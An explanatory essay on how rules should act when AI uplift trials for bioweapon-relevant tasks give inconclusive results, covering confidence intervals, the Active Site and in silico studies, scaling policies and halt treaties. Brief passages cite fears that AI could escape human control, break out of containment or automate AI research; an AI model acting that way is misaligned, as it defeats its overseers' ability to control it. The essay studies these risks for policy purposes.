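# Default actions when AI uplift trials are inconclusive

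## Uplift trials and the rules that act on them

An uplift trial measures how much better people perform a task when they have access to an AI model. In AI safety, the tasks of most concern are steps towards making a biological or chemical weapon, so researchers test people on harmless substitutes. The fear is that a model could replace an expert adviser and so enable many more people to make such weapons. AI developers and governments use the results to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, or whether work on it should stop.

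The decision is fairly easy when the result is clear. If people with the model succeed far more often than people without it, the case for stopping is plain. If they do no better, and the trial was large enough to detect a difference, work can go on. But a trial can also end with people with the model doing somewhat better in a sample so small that the data fit both a harmless model and a dangerous one. Someone still has to decide right away whether the training run resumes, whether the company's engineers may keep using the model, and whether customers get it. A rule's default action is what it requires in that situation. Even a rule that doesn't cover this case has a default, because the training run will either continue or not.

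### How a trial works

Uplift trials use a design from medicine. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, or arms. One arm can use the model, while the control arm has only what people could use anyway, such as search engines and textbooks. Random assignment should make the arms similar in skill and motivation, so a difference in results too large for chance to explain can be attributed to the model. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such work, and 15 of the 16 studies they discussed had this randomized design. Before a trial starts, the researchers also name a primary outcome, the one measurement by which they will judge the trial, such as whether a participant completes a laboratory task within a set time.

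Suppose 200 novices attempt a task, 100 with the model and 100 in a control arm without it. Sixteen complete it with the model and 10 without. The risk ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it, here 16% / 10% = 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Another 200 people would produce somewhat different counts, so researchers also report a confidence interval, the range of ratios compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. The common approximation uses the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is √(1/16 − 1/100 + 1/10 − 1/100), about 0.38. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval from 0.76 to 3.35.

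Suppose the developer had decided that a doubling of the success rate, a ratio of 2, is dangerous. The interval contains both 1 and 2, so the trial is compatible with a model that gives no help and with one that triples a novice's chances. Many other results would also have been inconclusive. With 10 successes in the control arm, the other arm would need at least 38 for the whole interval to lie above 2, and at most 8 for the whole interval to lie below it. Any count from 9 to 37 would neither establish that the model crosses the threshold nor rule it out. The invented trial is also larger than most real ones, since the median study in the interviews of Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants in total.

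If a task is so hard that nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio's denominator is zero. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the same ratio as the main measure of uplift and treat an infinite value as a flag for a new capability that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That seems right for a task that no novice could ever do unaided. But in a small trial, one success in the AI arm and none in the control arm also gives an infinite ratio, even though one success is very little evidence.

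How far any such number applies to weapons is a separate question. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024) describes an experiment that would settle it. Researchers would give determined people without deep expertise some money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers test parts of the work with a harmless substitute. Karnofsky's experiment would also measure two things, whether people with the model succeed reasonably often and whether they outperform the control group. A risk ratio measures only the second. It is 3 whether the success rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 or from 20% to 60%.

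One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that studies tend to measure how well people use a model now, while those deciding whether to launch it want to know how well users will do after a few years of practice. A precise result for today's volunteers can therefore leave that decision unresolved.

### What a prespecified rule contains

A prespecified rule sets, before the trial, which results lead to which actions. It needs a threshold, such as a risk ratio of 2; a statistical standard for how strong the evidence must be and which side has to supply it; an action for each kind of result; and a named person or body to make the decision. For the invented trial, the rule might be that the chief executive stops training if the whole 95% interval lies above 2, and training continues if the whole interval lies below 2. That rule doesn't cover an interval from 0.76 to 3.35.

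The same numbers show why all this should be written down early. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. With a threshold of 5, the invented trial is conclusive, because the 95% interval ends at 3.35, and the developer may carry on. With a threshold of 2, the trial is inconclusive. With a threshold of 3, the result depends on the confidence level, because the 95% interval includes 3 but the 90% interval ends at 2.98. Both levels are in ordinary use. A company with a product waiting could therefore pick whichever combination cleared its model, quite possibly in good faith, if it had not committed to one beforehand. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to register their plans with national AI safety institutes before collecting data, in restricted archives because the plans may contain dangerous detail.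 They also ask that a claim of safety rest on a test showing that the effect lies within bounds set in advance, rather than on a failure to find a significant difference.

There is also a political argument for deciding early. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), policy director at METR, a nonprofit that designs tests for dangerous capabilities, points out that people can accept the same conditional rule whether they expect such capabilities soon or think they are far off. If the sceptics are right, the condition is never met and they give up little by agreeing to it. Painter adds that such rules have led companies to hire more people for security and safety, because that work could one day delay the next model.

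However, the bargain depends on tests that give clear answers. When results are inconclusive, the default action determines who bears the consequences. Halting means that sceptics lose months of work even if they are right about the model, while continuing exposes the people who feared the model to a risk they thought the rule had removed.

### What a halt can stop

"Halt" can refer to stopping at least four activities: further training, use of the model inside the company, deployment to the public, and release of the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model. These activities carry different dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) separates the risks of using a model from the risks of merely having one. Weights can be stolen even if no customer has ever used the model. A model being tested in a trial already has weights, so pausing training prevents a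 more capable successor but doesn't protect the current model from theft. To prevent that theft, the developer has to improve its security or delete the weights.

The same policy set out a graded response. If a test crossed its warning level and the required security was not in place, Anthropic was to pause training before investigating whether the test had been too cautious, and resume only once the result had been explained. A result just below the warning level did not trigger a pause. If the model had already passed into the next level of danger, the company would lock access to the weights at once, and its chief executive and security chief would meet with others to consider deleting them. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than earlier tests had suggested, the company would stop deploying it to new customers and review existing ones, but it did not expect to withdraw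 the model in most cases. Internal use had its own controls at the higher level, including automatic monitoring and logs kept for at least 30 days.

Releasing a model's weights is the hardest step to undo, because a developer can shut down its own service but cannot recall copies of a file. Karnofsky notes that anyone who has the weights can use current techniques to remove or bypass the safeguards. He suggests a separate condition for open release. He also grants that open models have large benefits, so some risks might justify restricting a company's own service but not banning the publication of weights.

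Developers' rules do not all cover the same activities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve published policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Six policies contain both (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft). Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions for halting deployment but not development.

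### Where the commitments came from

By Painter's account, METR formulated the idea of tying safeguards to capabilities in early 2023, with advice from Paul Christiano and others. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It defined ascending AI safety levels, each with a description of dangerous capabilities and a list of safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models got ahead of its ability to protect them. To allow for error, it set its tests to trigger below the level of real concern, with a margin of six times the effective computing power, and planned to test at every fourfold increase in that power. The policy also listed uplift trials as an option for checking safeguards before deployment. Such a trial would compare people with and without the model, all with about as much expertise as a real attacker.

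In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies along these lines, and four more joined later. In the text, which Karnofsky quotes, they commit to setting thresholds for intolerable risk, checking whether a model has breached them and, in the extreme, not developing or deploying a model if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold. The companies make the assessment themselves. The passages on thresholds contain no instructions for inconclusive assessments.

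Karnofsky's paper followed in September 2024 and gave the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if necessary the developer delays until they are. (He had worked on the idea with METR in 2023, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.) In his main example, a model has the capability if its advice would give a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000, and six months a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. One possible reading of "substantial" is "greater than 10 percent". The rule provides only for models that have the capability and models that lack it. Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out entirely that a given model has it, and he recommends a buffer, so that safeguards start when tests suggest that the capability is near. But a trial can be just as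 inconclusive about whether a model has reached that earlier point.

Developers set their own rules and can change them. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) differs from the first version and has chapters on a safety roadmap and risk reports. According to METR, California now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and to comply with it. The developer still chooses where the thresholds lie. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for further legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he rejected a general pause. Under his proposal, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises it, regulators could block training that poses an unacceptable risk. He gives no values for the thresholds.

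No international agreement made public by early December 2026 appears to contain a rule for halting training, whether the evidence is clear or not. The closest is a call issued in Paris in November, in which developers commit to providing ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the French communiqué included neither a timetable nor sanctions. The understandings between the United States and China cover a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) and human involvement in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

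A company or group of states writing such a rule has four main options for the default. The rule can require a halt until the evidence shows that uplift is below the threshold. It can allow provisional continuation, in which training or deployment proceeds under added safeguards while the question stays open. It can require another trial and base the decision on its result. Or it can let work continue as before unless a trial shows that uplift has reached the threshold.

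## What makes a trial result inconclusive

All four defaults apply to inconclusive results, so a rule has to define "inconclusive" exactly. Let T be the threshold risk ratio, and let the trial's confidence interval run from L to U. If U is below T, the trial rules out uplift as large as the threshold. If L is above T, the trial shows that the model has crossed the threshold. In all other cases, the result is inconclusive. With T = 2, an interval from 0.8 to 1.7 rules the threshold out, an interval from 2.3 to 4.1 shows that the model has crossed it, and the invented trial's interval, from 0.76 to 3.35, does neither.

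A single threshold of 2 can look arbitrary, because a ratio of 1.9 is hardly safer than a ratio of 2.1. A rule can instead have two boundaries, A and B, where its writers would accept uplift below A but not above B. Work continues if the interval's upper end, U, is below A, and stops if its lower end, L, is above B. If A is 1.5 and B is 3, an interval from 1.8 to 2.6 is unresolved, even though the trial measured the effect fairly precisely. Two boundaries always leave at least as many results unresolved as a single threshold between them would.

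A default reduces the three zones to two. Under a rule-out standard, the threshold counts as crossed unless the evidence excludes it, so work continues if U is below T and stops otherwise. Under a rule-in standard, the threshold counts as crossed only when the evidence shows it, so work stops if L is above T and continues otherwise.

The choice between these standards determines who has to produce the evidence. A small trial gives a wide interval. Under a rule-out standard, a wide interval hurts the developer, who must pay for a trial large enough to lower U. Under a rule-in standard, it hurts whoever wants the work to stop, and those people seldom control the model or the testing budget. In the invented trial, 29 of the possible success counts were unresolved. At any of those counts, training would stop under a rule-out standard but continue under a rule-in standard.

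### The Active Site trial

The largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory had an unresolved result, at least if the threshold is a doubling. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the trial, which was run by the research organisation Active Site. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with hardly any laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks with harmless materials, with training only in safety and how to use AI models. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that stands in for the essential steps of producing a virus, and the primary outcome was completing all three.

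The 76 people in the control arm could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who judged the samples did not know which arm they came from.

Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is inconclusive if the threshold T is 2, which falls inside that interval, but it rules out a T of 3. Under a rule-out standard, a training run would therefore stay on hold with the lower threshold and proceed with the higher one.

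The verdict at T = 3 is also fragile. One more success in the arm with the models would have raised the upper end of the interval, recalculated by the same method, to about 3.1, leaving the result unresolved at 3 as well. At T = 2, given five successes in the control arm, the approximation used for the invented trial leaves every count from 3 to 25 in the arm with the models unresolved. To show a doubling, the trial needed 26 successes among the 77 in that arm, or about a third.

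Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They chose this post-hoc analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had named in advance. For a "typical" task, it gives a risk ratio of 1.42 and a 95% probability, on the model's assumptions, that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62. (The primary result has the same upper end, apparently by coincidence.) For the core sequence, it gives 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. All these figures leave T = 2 unresolved and rule out T = 3. However, the post-hoc estimate for the core sequence would also rule out T = 2.5 and the primary result would not, so a rule has to name the analysis as well as the threshold.

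The trial gives little guidance on where T should lie. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports one attempt to connect laboratory uplift with real-world danger. Forecasters predicted that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would go with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Vaccaro and colleagues also use a ratio of five as an example. With T = 5, the Active Site result is conclusive by a wide margin. But the forecast is a judgement about a link nobody has observed, and a government that found even a 50% rise in the likelihood of an outbreak intolerable would want a lower threshold.

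### Why the trial had so little power

Active Site had expected many more people to succeed. Its researchers predicted from pilot simulations that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the arm with the models would complete the core sequence. On those assumptions, about 75 people per arm would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) gave lower estimates of 12% and 27%, but these were also far too high.

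The precision of a risk ratio depends more on the number of successes than on the number of participants, because the largest terms in the standard error formula are one divided by the number of successes in each arm. The plan implied about 14 successes in the control arm and 31 in the other, but the trial produced 5 and 4.

Hong and colleagues calculate from the control arm's actual success rate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. Odds are successes divided by failures, so 5 successes among 76 people are odds of 5 to 71. Doubling those odds raises the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, a risk ratio of about 1.9. If a model nearly doubled a novice's chance of success, the trial would therefore have had an almost two-in-three chance of missing the effect.

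Even a trial that went to plan would not have settled whether the risk ratio was above or below T = 2. With 14 successes in the control arm and 31 in the other, the risk ratio is about 2.2, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3.8. The models would clearly have helped, but they might or might not have doubled the success rate. Active Site designed the trial to detect whether the models helped at all, which is a sensible scientific aim. A trial used to apply a rule has to distinguish the effect from T instead, which takes many more people if the expected effect is close to T.

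### "No significant difference" and "no uplift"

The primary result was that the arms did not differ significantly. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the models made no difference. Nine successes split almost evenly between two arms would not be surprising in that case, but they also would not be very surprising if the models raised a novice's chances by half. The upper limit on the uplift comes from the interval, not the test, and it is 2.62.

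An effect can also be significant but below the threshold. An interval from 1.2 to 1.8 is entirely above 1, so the model helps people, but work can continue under the rule if T = 2. The rule should therefore avoid the word "significant", or at least specify the value that the difference must be significantly above or below.

Much of the remaining data from the Active Site trial suggests that the models gave some help. The arm with the models had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In a basic task of keeping cells growing, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. People with the models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the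 arm with the models had the higher completion rate for 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes the pattern as a positive trend.

These findings are weaker than they look in a list. The researchers did not correct for testing several secondary outcomes, participants could choose which tasks to attempt, and the step-by-step analysis was exploratory. The researchers also found no clear link between how much participants used the models and how well they did. Still, citing the trial as proof that mid-2025 models gave novices no help goes against most of its numbers.

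A co-author, writing for METR (2026), reports that the trial's result surprised most domain experts and superforecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also measured what novices can do unaided, which experts had disagreed about. So an inconclusive result can be informative about the risk even if it doesn't show whether the uplift is above or below T.

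### A computer-based study with the opposite result

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026), also from February 2026, reported a large uplift. Novices had eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific fields did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, in just one of those two conditions. Most of the models were from the same generation as those Active Site used, so newer models cannot explain much of the difference between the studies.

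Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts, who had used the internet but no models, on three of the four sets with expert results. They did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a design problem for which every participant received the central published paper. The control group scored 0.582 and the group with the models 0.534, a difference too small to matter. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the need to search the literature, where a model could have helped most. If so, the measured uplift depends heavily on what the control group already has.

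Here is how the estimates fall into the three zones at three possible thresholds.

| Estimate | 95% interval | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, core sequence: 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | unresolved | ruled out | ruled out |
| Hong and colleagues, post-hoc estimate for a typical task: 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | unresolved | ruled out | ruled out |
| Zhang and colleagues, accuracy at a computer: 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 | shown | unresolved | unresolved |

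A rule that specifies only "T = 2" would thus halt work because of one study and apply its default to the other. But the ratios in the table measure different things. The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, although the paper describes it as a multiple of accuracy. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.4. With a starting accuracy of 5%, the interval converts to risk ratios of about 2.4 to 5.3, so the correction does not move the study into another zone at any of the three thresholds.

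The definition of success makes a much bigger difference. Zhang and colleagues scored answers to problems, often many per participant, whereas Hong and colleagues counted people who had finished weeks of manual work. Tripling the share of correct answers need not triple the share of people who complete a laboratory sequence, because a person with the right answer can still spoil the sample. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, infers that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That is plausible, but we can't tell how much greater by comparing an odds ratio for answers with a completion rate for people.

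### Which doubts more data can remove

A result can be inconclusive because the trial had too little data. This happened in the Active Site trial, and Zhang and colleagues mention earlier uplift studies with only 8 to 10 participants. More participants would fix this, but at success rates as low as Active Site's, it would take far more than the 153 in that trial. The width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of participants, so halving it takes about four times as many. An easier task, or a longer trial in which more people finish, would also help by producing more successes.

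A trial may instead measure the effect precisely and find it intermediate. If the rule has boundaries at 1.5 and 3 and the true ratio is 2.2, a trial with a million participants would put the whole interval very close to 2.2. The result would still be unresolved because nobody has decided whether 2.2 is acceptable, and more data cannot settle that. With a single threshold T, enough data will settle the matter unless the effect equals T exactly, but halving the distance between the effect and T on the logarithmic scale requires about four times as many participants. A rule with two boundaries should therefore give the middle band its own action, since requests for more data could go on forever.

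Studies can also conflict, or measure a proxy for the outcome that matters. Repeating the work of Hong and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues with ten times as many participants would probably measure their disagreement more precisely without resolving it. A confidence interval accounts for chance in who is assigned to which arm, but not for the possibility that the task, the people or the conditions were the wrong ones.

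Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described many problems that can make a trial inconclusive. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and constraints are different. They also have to pick one route to the harmful outcome to keep a study manageable, and one practitioner warned that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on the others. Participants know whether they have a model, and their expectations may affect their work. People in a control arm can easily use AI in secret, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. Secret use makes the two arms more alike and can hide an effect.

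Active Site dealt with some of this. It blocked AI tools on the control arm's devices and network, and no conclusion changed when Hong and colleagues left out the four control participants who admitted to occasional use. Other gaps remain. A real project would be harder in some respects, because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants never had to join the separate tasks into one continuous process. But participants also had only four hours a day, could not study the subject at home, and could not ask another person for help. Two in five of those with the models never uploaded an image, although models can diagnose some problems from a photograph. The co-author writing for METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

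More data can reduce doubts of this kind only if they come from a different kind of trial, such as one with more experienced people, another route or a longer period of practice. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on agreement among several studies with different designs, because a design that strengthens one kind of validity often weakens another. This is good advice for scientists, but a rule based on it must also specify what happens when the studies disagree.

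Finally, a result may concern a model that newer ones have superseded. The models can also change during a trial. The Active Site participants received two newer models in the closing weeks, and a practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed a model refusing far more requests after an update partway through the work. If the changes reach everyone in the arm at the same time, the comparison remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing set of models.

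There is direct evidence that the age of the models matters for the Active Site result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. One task began with choosing the right materials from a supplied set, which required no manual skill. Sixty people in the arm with the models requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. The notebooks showed that many had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Poor manual skill had looked like the main obstacle in the original analysis because only 12 people completed the task.

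Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implies. Bad choices, often made on a model's advice, had therefore stopped many people before their manual skill could affect the result. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and cope better with poorly written questions. They expect a trial with newer models could find more uplift. However, the 41% may overstate how well novices in general would do, since the 29 who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Models that give better advice in tests also may not improve people's results at the bench.

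No randomized laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been public by early December 2026, and Rodriguez and colleagues described such trials in November as still to come. A new trial would help if its result arrived before the models changed again, whereas enlarging the 2025 trial would only make the estimate for the old models more precise. Until then, a developer can use the Active Site trial to rule out a threefold uplift for the models of mid-2025. Applying that conclusion to a 2026 model requires assuming that the newer model is no more helpful, which the reanalysis gives reason to doubt.

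## Halting until the threshold is ruled out

The most cautious default is to apply the rule-out standard and halt work until better evidence excludes T. With T = 2, this default would have stopped training after the Active Site result, even though slightly fewer people completed the core sequence with the models than without them. That result alone hardly justifies such a drastic step, so the argument for halting has to come from outside the trial.

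### The case for stopping

The argument's first premise is that the harm could be severe. A contagious disease can kill people far from where someone released it, and nobody can take it back. The most committed advocates of a halt are mainly worried about a different harm. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a worldwide halt for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, mainly because they fear that AI much smarter than people would escape human control and cause extinction. They list biological weapons among the catastrophes that humanity could probably survive. A rule about uplift therefore can't rely on the extinction argument, but a survivable pandemic is severe enough for this premise.

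A halt can be reversed, because developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the last one. A mistaken halt wastes time and money, while a mistaken continuation may put a dangerous model into the world permanently, so even a small chance of wrongly continuing can outweigh a large chance of wrongly halting. But delay can also do permanent harm. Patients may die waiting for a treatment, and rivals can use the lost months to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

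The developer is in the best position to produce the missing evidence because it has the model, can switch off the filters that would distort a trial, and can pay for more participants. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, point out that other dangerous industries already require companies to produce evidence of safety. A company that designs a nuclear reactor, for example, must show that it expects core damage less than once in 10,000 years. But a developer that loses money during the halt has a strong incentive to interpret its own trial favorably. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) would make providers responsible for supplying evidence of capabilities, and calls for independent assessment where their incentives threaten a credible review.

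The last premise is that trials tend to understate what a model will later make possible. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn that evaluators who fail to draw out a model's full abilities will wrongly conclude that it lacks them. Active Site's participants did not get everything out of their models, since two in five never uploaded an image. People may also find better ways to use a model after the trial. Scher and colleagues want continued testing of old models partly because a new prompting method could make one perform much better.

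This premise is safer as a claim about capability than about uplift. Uplift compares people who have AI with people who have only the internet, and a few years of practice would help both groups, so the risk ratio could stay the same or even fall. If the METR co-author is right that nobody knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect, a rule shouldn't assume that the error always goes one way.

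Even if all four premises hold, they support stopping whichever activity carries the risk, which may not be training. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) identifies a similar gap in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that inspired MIRI's draft. The book argues at length that building superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, but it gives much less support for the claims that a treaty is the best way to avert it and that states must adopt one now.

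### Who proposes a halt

Barnett and Thiergart come closest to proposing a rule for unresolved trials. They suggest that regulation could stop development if evaluations show a sufficiently high probability of danger, or if the developer has not adequately justified the assumptions behind its evaluations. For an existing model, the assumptions are that the evaluators considered all the relevant routes to harm, used test tasks that are good proxies for the dangerous ones, and drew out the model's abilities. Outside experts would review the justifications, and for high-risk systems the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability".

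Barnett and Thiergart's proposal is in one respect stricter than a rule about confidence intervals. The Active Site trial excludes a fivefold uplift, but development would still stop if the reviewers doubted that its tasks covered the routes a real attacker might take. Barnett and Thiergart do not list sample size among their assumptions, but their reasoning easily applies to it, because a trial too small to exclude T can't support a claim that uplift is below T. They think developers may be able to justify the assumptions about human misuse, so a halt over biological uplift could end. They see no way at present to justify several of the assumptions about AI acting on its own.

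Wasil and colleagues base their proposal on risk instead of test results. A regulator would set a maximum acceptable risk for each kind of catastrophe, and the developer would have to show that its activities stay below it. Their illustrative figure for biological weapons is 1 in 100,000, though they don't say over what period. They also endorse a passage in the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, under which development and deployment should cease where catastrophic risks are present. That wording doesn't settle an inconclusive case, because the trial failed to establish whether the risk is present.

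The treaty drafts would limit training without waiting for a trial. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett (2023), and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) are early proposals for limiting frontier development, and the second is a draft global moratorium. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. Their draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

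An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, considers smaller steps that would only keep a later halt possible, but advises against them on the grounds that the situation probably won't become much clearer before it is too late. If that is right, waiting for a decisive uplift trial is a mistake. But the argument concerns superintelligence, and a trial of novices at a laboratory bench can give clearer results with more participants.

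These proposals are also less independent than their number suggests. Barnett co-wrote both *Declare and Justify* and the 2025 agreement.

### The terms of a provisional halt

A halt meant to be temporary needs terms for ending it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most focus on how a dissatisfied state may leave. Finke therefore drafted terms for ending an agreement that caps the computing power used in training. The table compares his terms with those of Scher and colleagues and with an invented rule for an uplift trial.

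| Term | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Invented rule for an uplift trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Training above a computing limit | Public access, release of weights and training, each listed separately |
| Start | When the agreement enters into force | When the agreement enters into force | When the result arrives, or on a fixed date if it is late |
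| Evidence that lifts it | Left open; suggestions include proven alignment methods and strong controls on misuse | Conditions that a new organisation proposes during the halt | An interval wholly below T, or proof that named safeguards work |
| Maximum length | None | 5 years, with a possible extension of 2 | 6 months, renewable once |
| Who decides on renewal | Nobody needs to renew it; the United States and China must agree to end it | The member states | A named body outside the company |

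The start date matters because trials take time. Active Site's participants worked for eight weeks, and recruitment and analysis took longer still. If a halt begins only when the result arrives, training continues during the trial and the developer gains from finishing late. A fixed start date removes that incentive. For urgent cases, Scher and colleagues let the head of their technical body tighten the limits on training immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the two governments approve it. The same rule would suit a trial that is alarming but incomplete, since someone could act at once without gaining the power to stop work indefinitely.

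The scope of a halt is hard to define. Finke notes that AI can keep improving under a limit on computing power, because better algorithms and data get more out of the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about two years, and their ban would no longer cover it, so they also restrict research. A developer's own halt avoids this problem if it covers any model expected to be more capable than the one in the trial, whatever its size, but outsiders would find compliance harder to check.

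The evidence that lifts the halt also has to be hard to fake. Finke wants a condition that tracks the real level of risk even when companies try hard to meet its literal terms, or when opponents try to keep the halt in place. He finds a period without AI incidents to be a weak condition. Someone could stage an incident to prolong the halt, and good behaviour by restricted models is little evidence of how unrestricted ones would behave. An uplift trial does better on both counts, provided that people outside the company choose the tasks and analyse the data.

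### Whether a training halt reaches the risk

A model in training gives no advice to anyone outside the company. To misuse it, a person has to reach it through a public service, a stolen copy or an open release. Limiting deployment blocks the first route, and the developer gives up much less than it would by halting training because it can keep learning about the model. A training halt also may not reduce the risk at all. Active Site tested models that were already in public use, but without their filters. Stopping work on their successors would not have changed who could use the tested models.

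Governments can also cut off access quickly. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes how the US government intervened in June 2026, three days after the public release of an Anthropic model. According to the headline of a news report it cites, the company had 90 minutes to take the model down. But a determined user can ask a great many questions in three days, so the limit works better if it applies before release.

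The most direct argument for halting development is that a model could be stolen. Barnett and Thiergart observe that someone could steal an inadequately secured model and use it to cause harm, so some models may be unsafe even to create. The tests also assume that evaluators can normally see more of a model's abilities than attackers can, because evaluators can work with a version that has had no safety training and adapt it further. Theft undermines this assumption, since a thief with the weights can do the same. Wasil and colleagues therefore treat protection against theft as part of the case for safety, and cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as a precedent.

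This reply supports a halt only while security is too weak, and only for models that do not yet exist. The groups most capable of stealing well-guarded weights are also probably not the novices whose uplift the trial measured. Novices would benefit if the thieves then sold or published the weights, which is possible but adds another step.

The risk from internal use is a weaker reply for biology. A company's staff can use a model long before the public can, and one of them might have bad intentions, but they are relatively few, and the company can verify their identities and log their queries. Internal use matters more for other dangers. Scher and colleagues worry about models that could automate AI research, and Barnett and Thiergart about models that could break out of containment. An uplift trial with novices doesn't measure either ability. Pausing the next training run also doesn't stop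 employees from using the current model, so a rule meant to address the risk from internal use has to restrict that use explicitly.

Later release is a more serious problem for developers that publish their weights. Scher and colleagues concede that people will keep using the powerful models already published, and their draft tries only to prevent large modifications to them. A developer could promise to keep an uncleared model private, and training would not need to halt while the promise held. However, companies can rewrite their own policies, and one that has spent a lot of money on a model will want to sell or publish it. If a company routinely releases everything it trains, the start of training is close to the last point at which anyone can stop the release.

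Scher and colleagues argue for stopping further gains in capability before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards governance has to control the use of models as well as their training, which requires more invasive measures. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can show how much warning developers would have. The early signs of a dangerous capability may appear only shortly before the capability itself, or at the same time. An inconclusive trial makes this worse because developers don't know how close the current model already is to the threshold.

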